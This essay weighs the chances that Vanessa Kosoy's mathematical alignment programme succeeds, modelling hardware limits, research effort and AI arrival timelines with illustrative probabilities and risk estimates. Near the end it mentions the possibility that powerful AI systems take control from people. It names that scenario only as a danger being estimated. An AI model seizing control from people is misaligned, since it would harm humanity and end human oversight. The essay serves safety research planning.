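*Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026), her most recent result, concerns the limits on computing. It gives fast algorithms that predict the next symbol in a sequence, with a proven limit on how many mistakes they make. Solomonoff induction, the theoretical ideal for this task, predicts as well in the long run as any predictor a computer could run, but like AIXI it can't run on a computer.

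The limit depends on how repetitive the sequence is. Let n be the length of the sequence and m the number of steps in the shortest recipe that builds it by joining earlier pieces together. Kosoy's main algorithm makes at most about m × log n mistakes, apart from a constant factor. For example, one sequence starts with 0 and repeatedly adds a copy of itself with the 0s and 1s swapped, giving 01, then 0110, then 01101001. A recipe of about 40 steps produces its first million symbols. The logarithm of a million to base 2 is about 20, so the limit is about 800 mistakes, times the constant. A random sequence has no short recipe, so its limit is about as large as n and guarantees nothing.

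This is good evidence that a program can look for simple patterns without impossible amounts of computing, but much weaker evidence that anyone can build a capable agent with goals they have proved to be safe. The sequences contain no randomness, and the algorithms only predict, so they never have to choose an action or recover from a bad one. Kosoy hopes to extend the work to random processes and then to agents that pursue rewards.

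The effort is also very small. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding request to hire a third researcher, Kosoy says that CORAL consisted of herself and Alex Appel and had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. The funding site marks the request as not funded.

### A hardware limit can help or hurt

Scarce computing power delays the danger if it holds back every kind of powerful AI, which is why Allyn-Feuer and Sanders counted affordable computing among their ten conditions for transformative AGI. But if only the safe method needs too much computing power, people will be able to build the dangerous system but not the safe one.

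Both effects can occur together. Suppose a dangerous system needs 16 times as much computing as anyone can afford today, and an equally capable safe system needs ten times as much as the dangerous one. If the amount people can afford doubles every year, the dangerous system becomes affordable in 4 years and the safe one in 7.3. If it doubles every two years, the figures are 8 years and 14.6. Slower growth gives researchers four more years to find a theory, but it also lengthens the period in which only the dangerous system is affordable from 3.3 years to 6.6. If growth stopped permanently at fifty times today's level, the safe system would never become affordable.

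A chip shortage should therefore please someone who thinks safety takes little extra computing power and worry someone who thinks it takes a lot. Nobody has good evidence about how much extra a system based on Kosoy's theory would need. In a footnote, she lists three possible sources of the extra computation: an unusual training objective, precautions against irreversible mistakes, and precautions against calculations that have harmful side effects. She writes that the extra amount might be small, or that researchers might one day prove that a large one is unavoidable. Her plan includes a stage at which people could build the system only in a utopian scenario, for instance if all work on more capable AI stopped and they had a hundred years.

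The cost may depend on whether the theory explains deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, or replaces it. Kosoy told the interviewer Will Petillo in December 2023 that nobody has a good theory of why deep learning works. If her theory provides one, companies might be able to make their existing systems safe with modest changes. If it leads to a new kind of algorithm instead, that algorithm would have to compete with deep learning, which engineers have been improving for well over a decade.

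How much companies would pay for safety is just as uncertain. A company about to spend $1 billion on training a model might accept $1.3 billion for a safe version, but would be very unlikely to accept $100 billion. Dung and Mai expect companies to resist even known safer techniques when these require large sacrifices.

### Three numbers, then two kinds of future

For illustration, suppose there is a 60% chance that people can find a usable theory. If they can, there is a 70% chance that available hardware can run the method, and if it can, a 40% chance that the method is ready in time. The chance of success is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 17%.

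These numbers leave out a common cause. If dangerous AI arrives early, researchers have less time to find a theory and engineers have less time to make the resulting method cheap. Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely, and that the chances differ as follows:

| | Early arrival | Late arrival | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A usable theory is possible | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| The method is affordable | 50% | 90% | 70% |
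| It arrives in time | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| All three | 3% | 38% | 20% |

The averages are the same as before, but success rises from 17% to 20% because the good chances for hardware and timing now occur together. The theory row doesn't vary because whether a theory is possible depends on mathematics, not on when a company builds something.

The other 80% consists of a 40% chance that the theory is intractable, an 18% chance that the theory works but the method needs too much hardware, and a 22% chance that a method within hardware limits comes too late. These figures depend on the order of the questions, because a future with two faults counts only under the one listed first. The 40% therefore doesn't show that intractable theory is the main danger. Suppose that within each kind of future, lateness is equally likely with or without the other faults. Listing lateness first would then raise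 its share from 22% to 60% and lower that of intractable theory from 40% to 16%.

Removing the obstacles one at a time is a better way to compare them. If a theory were certain to be possible, the chance of success would rise from 20% to 34%. If the method were certain to run within hardware limits, it would rise to 24%, and if the method were certain to arrive in time, it would rise to 42%. On these numbers, being too late lowers the chance of success the most.

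Cutting the chance of early arrival from 50% to 20% raises the chance of success to 31%, with no change in the theory or the hardware. Each ten-point cut in the chance of early arrival adds about three and a half points to the chance of success.

The estimate also depends on why dangerous AI arrives late. The 90% for hardware depends on computing getting cheaper while people wait. If dangerous AI is late because chips are scarce, the safe method may be no more affordable than before. With hardware at 50% whether dangerous AI arrives early or late, the chance of success falls from 20% to 12%. Cutting the chance of early arrival to 20% then raises it only to 17%.

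### How soon is early?

Forecasts provide some evidence about the chance of early arrival, whereas the 60% given to theory has no such support. If "early" means before 2035, someone who trusts the Metaculus median of 2032 that Growiec and Prettner cite for transformative AI should put the chance of early arrival above 50%. At 70%, the chance of success is 13%. A system might also become dangerous before it counts as transformative.

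When Kosoy spoke to Petillo, she called the idea of AGI within ten years a little extreme and thought that AI capable of threatening humanity was still multiple decades away. Someone who shares that view and gives early arrival only a 10% chance gets a 34% chance of success. MIRI, which spent most of its earlier years on mathematical theory, had already turned to influencing policy because it thought too little time was left for the theory. People with such different timelines could agree on every mathematical question and still disagree about whether a young mathematician should join Kosoy's group.

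Kosoy also wants to test the theory's assumptions against physics, biology and cognitive science, and to study scaled-down models, before anyone uses the theory to build something powerful. A proof completed a month before a dangerous system arrives would therefore probably be too late.

### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

The chances that a theory is possible and that it arrives in time are hard to judge because nobody knows how much work it needs, even to within a factor of ten. This is typical of research. We can estimate the cost of giving every child a laptop fairly well because most of the work is repetition. We can't estimate the work needed to prove a famous conjecture that well, because it only has to be proved once and there is nothing very similar to compare it with.

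One simple approach is to treat each doubling of the required effort as equally likely, between some lower and upper limit. Suppose people have already spent x researcher-years on a problem without solving it, where a researcher-year is one person's work for a year, and that it will take at most y. The chance that they solve it by the time the total reaches z is then:

P(solved by z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

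For example, suppose that 30 researcher-years have gone into a theory like Kosoy's, and that finding a solution, if one exists, will take between 30 and 30,000. Both limits are invented. The table shows the chance of finding a theory, if one is possible, for efforts of different sizes that start in late 2026.

| Researchers | By late 2030 | By late 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 10% |
| 20 | 19% | 34% |
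| 200 | 48% | 66% |

The worked estimate gave a 70% chance of being in time under late arrival. By this model, that is very generous for a group of two, who would have only a 22% chance even if they had until 2080. Reaching 70% by 2040 would take about 270 researchers. With timing chances of 3% for early arrival and 22% for late arrival, the worked estimate's overall chance of success would fall from 20% to about 6%.

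The table assumes that twenty people do ten times as much work as two. Soares has argued that adding alignment researchers to the same programme doesn't help much, and one of his sixteen hurdles is that the work may be hard to divide. Kosoy thinks her agenda is an exception because it has many concrete problems that people could work on at the same time. If ten times as many people did only about three times as much work, twenty researchers would have a 20% chance by 2040, not 34%.

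Someone with no idea of the upper limit might instead suppose that each doubling of the total effort has the same chance of solving the problem if it is still unsolved. In the example above, the first doubling has a 10% chance. If every later doubling did too, the problem would still be unsolved 35% of the time after ten doublings. With the upper limit of 30,000, ten doublings are enough to solve it for certain, if it has a solution.

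Neither version uses what people know about the problem itself. Both give some chance that the solution will arrive next week, although Kosoy's plan has several stages left and nobody expects that. The 3% for 2030 is therefore probably too high. Progress on one part of a theory can also make a solution seem closer than it is, since most of the difficulty may be in another part. Fast prediction helps with the first of Kosoy's five gaps, but the hardest one could be finding out what a person wants.

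Failing to find a theory is also evidence that none is possible, and the more people have tried, the stronger that evidence is. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a theory is possible. If two researchers work until 2040 and find nothing, that chance should fall only to about 58%, but if two hundred do, it should fall to 34%. AI safety still lacks a mathematical theory after years of work, but few people have worked on it, so this is only weak evidence that no such theory is possible.

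### Buying time, and using it

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can slow superintelligence down until the world is ready, but doesn't think they can prevent it altogether.

In the table, moving the deadline from 2030 to 2040 raises the chance of a theory by about 6 percentage points for two researchers and about 18 for two hundred. Keeping the 2030 deadline but increasing the staff from two to twenty gives a 19% chance, almost double that of two researchers with a 2040 deadline. If adding researchers helps as little as Soares fears, more researchers and more time are worth about the same. Hiring eighteen mathematicians is also considerably easier than getting rival governments to agree on a ten-year delay, though the delay would help every other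 safety effort too.

Kosoy made a related point to Petillo. She said that policies that hold back dangerous AI only delay it, so people have to decide how to use the extra time, and she would use it to work on theory. If a plan instead relies on an agreement never to build such systems, the delay itself is most of what people need.

AI could also let a few researchers do the work of many. In July 2025 AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and such systems have become much better at mathematics since. If they made two researchers as productive as twenty, the chances would be those in the second row of the table. Theory may benefit more than other alignment work, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line, so people would not have to trust the system that wrote it. But the computer can't check whether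 the proof's assumptions fit the real world, and Kosoy expects people to have to be most careful there.

The same systems can speed up the development of dangerous AI. Suppose a theory needs ten years of research and then three years of human checking, and dangerous AI is fourteen years away. The theory is ready a year early. If AI makes both kinds of research four times as fast but can't speed up the checking, the theory takes 5.5 years and dangerous AI takes 3.5, so the theory is two years late. This example assumes that developing dangerous AI has no slow steps of its own, such as building data centres. If those steps took long enough, the theory could still come first.

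Evidence that AI can prove theorems therefore raises the chance of finding a theory much more clearly than it raises the chance of finding one in time. It would help to know how much AI speeds up alignment theory compared with capabilities research, but no one has measured this well.

### If this effort fails

If the theory-first effort has a 20% chance of success, the chance of catastrophe is below 80%, because humanity could survive by other routes, such as a ban, reliable oversight or a simpler way of aligning AI that needs no theory. If one of these works in half the cases where the theory-first effort fails, the chance of catastrophe is about 40%.

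Nobody has good evidence that the other routes would work half the time, and the figure probably shouldn't be the same for early and late arrival. Early arrival would also leave less time to negotiate a ban or test methods of oversight. Suppose the other routes save humanity 30% of the time after early arrival and 70% of the time after late arrival. The remaining risk is then 43%, only slightly more than the earlier 40%, but delay becomes much more valuable. Cutting the chance of early arrival to 20% now lowers the remaining risk from 43% to 29%. When the other routes worked half the time in every future, the same delay lowered it by only 5 points.

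The remaining 40% leads to catastrophe only if the danger is real. Powerful AI systems might turn out to have no reason to take control from people, or no ability to. If there is a 50% chance that the danger is real, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and if there is a 10% chance, it is 4%. Informed people disagree about this input more than any other, and no experiment has settled it. Even if all the other inputs are right, an error in this one could make the answer ten times too high.

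Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from between 40% and 50% to between 5% and 8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. If he is right, complete success by Kosoy's programme could lower the risk by at most 5 to 8 percentage points. Starting the programme would lower the risk by 1 to 1.6 points if it has a 20% chance of success, and by 0.3 to 0.5 points if it has the 6% chance that the model of unknown difficulty suggests for two researchers.

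Half a percentage point of extinction risk still amounts to about 40 million expected deaths among people alive today. Dalrymple's own agency helps fund Kosoy's group. At $400,000 a year, the programme would be a bargain even if its chance of success were a hundred times smaller.
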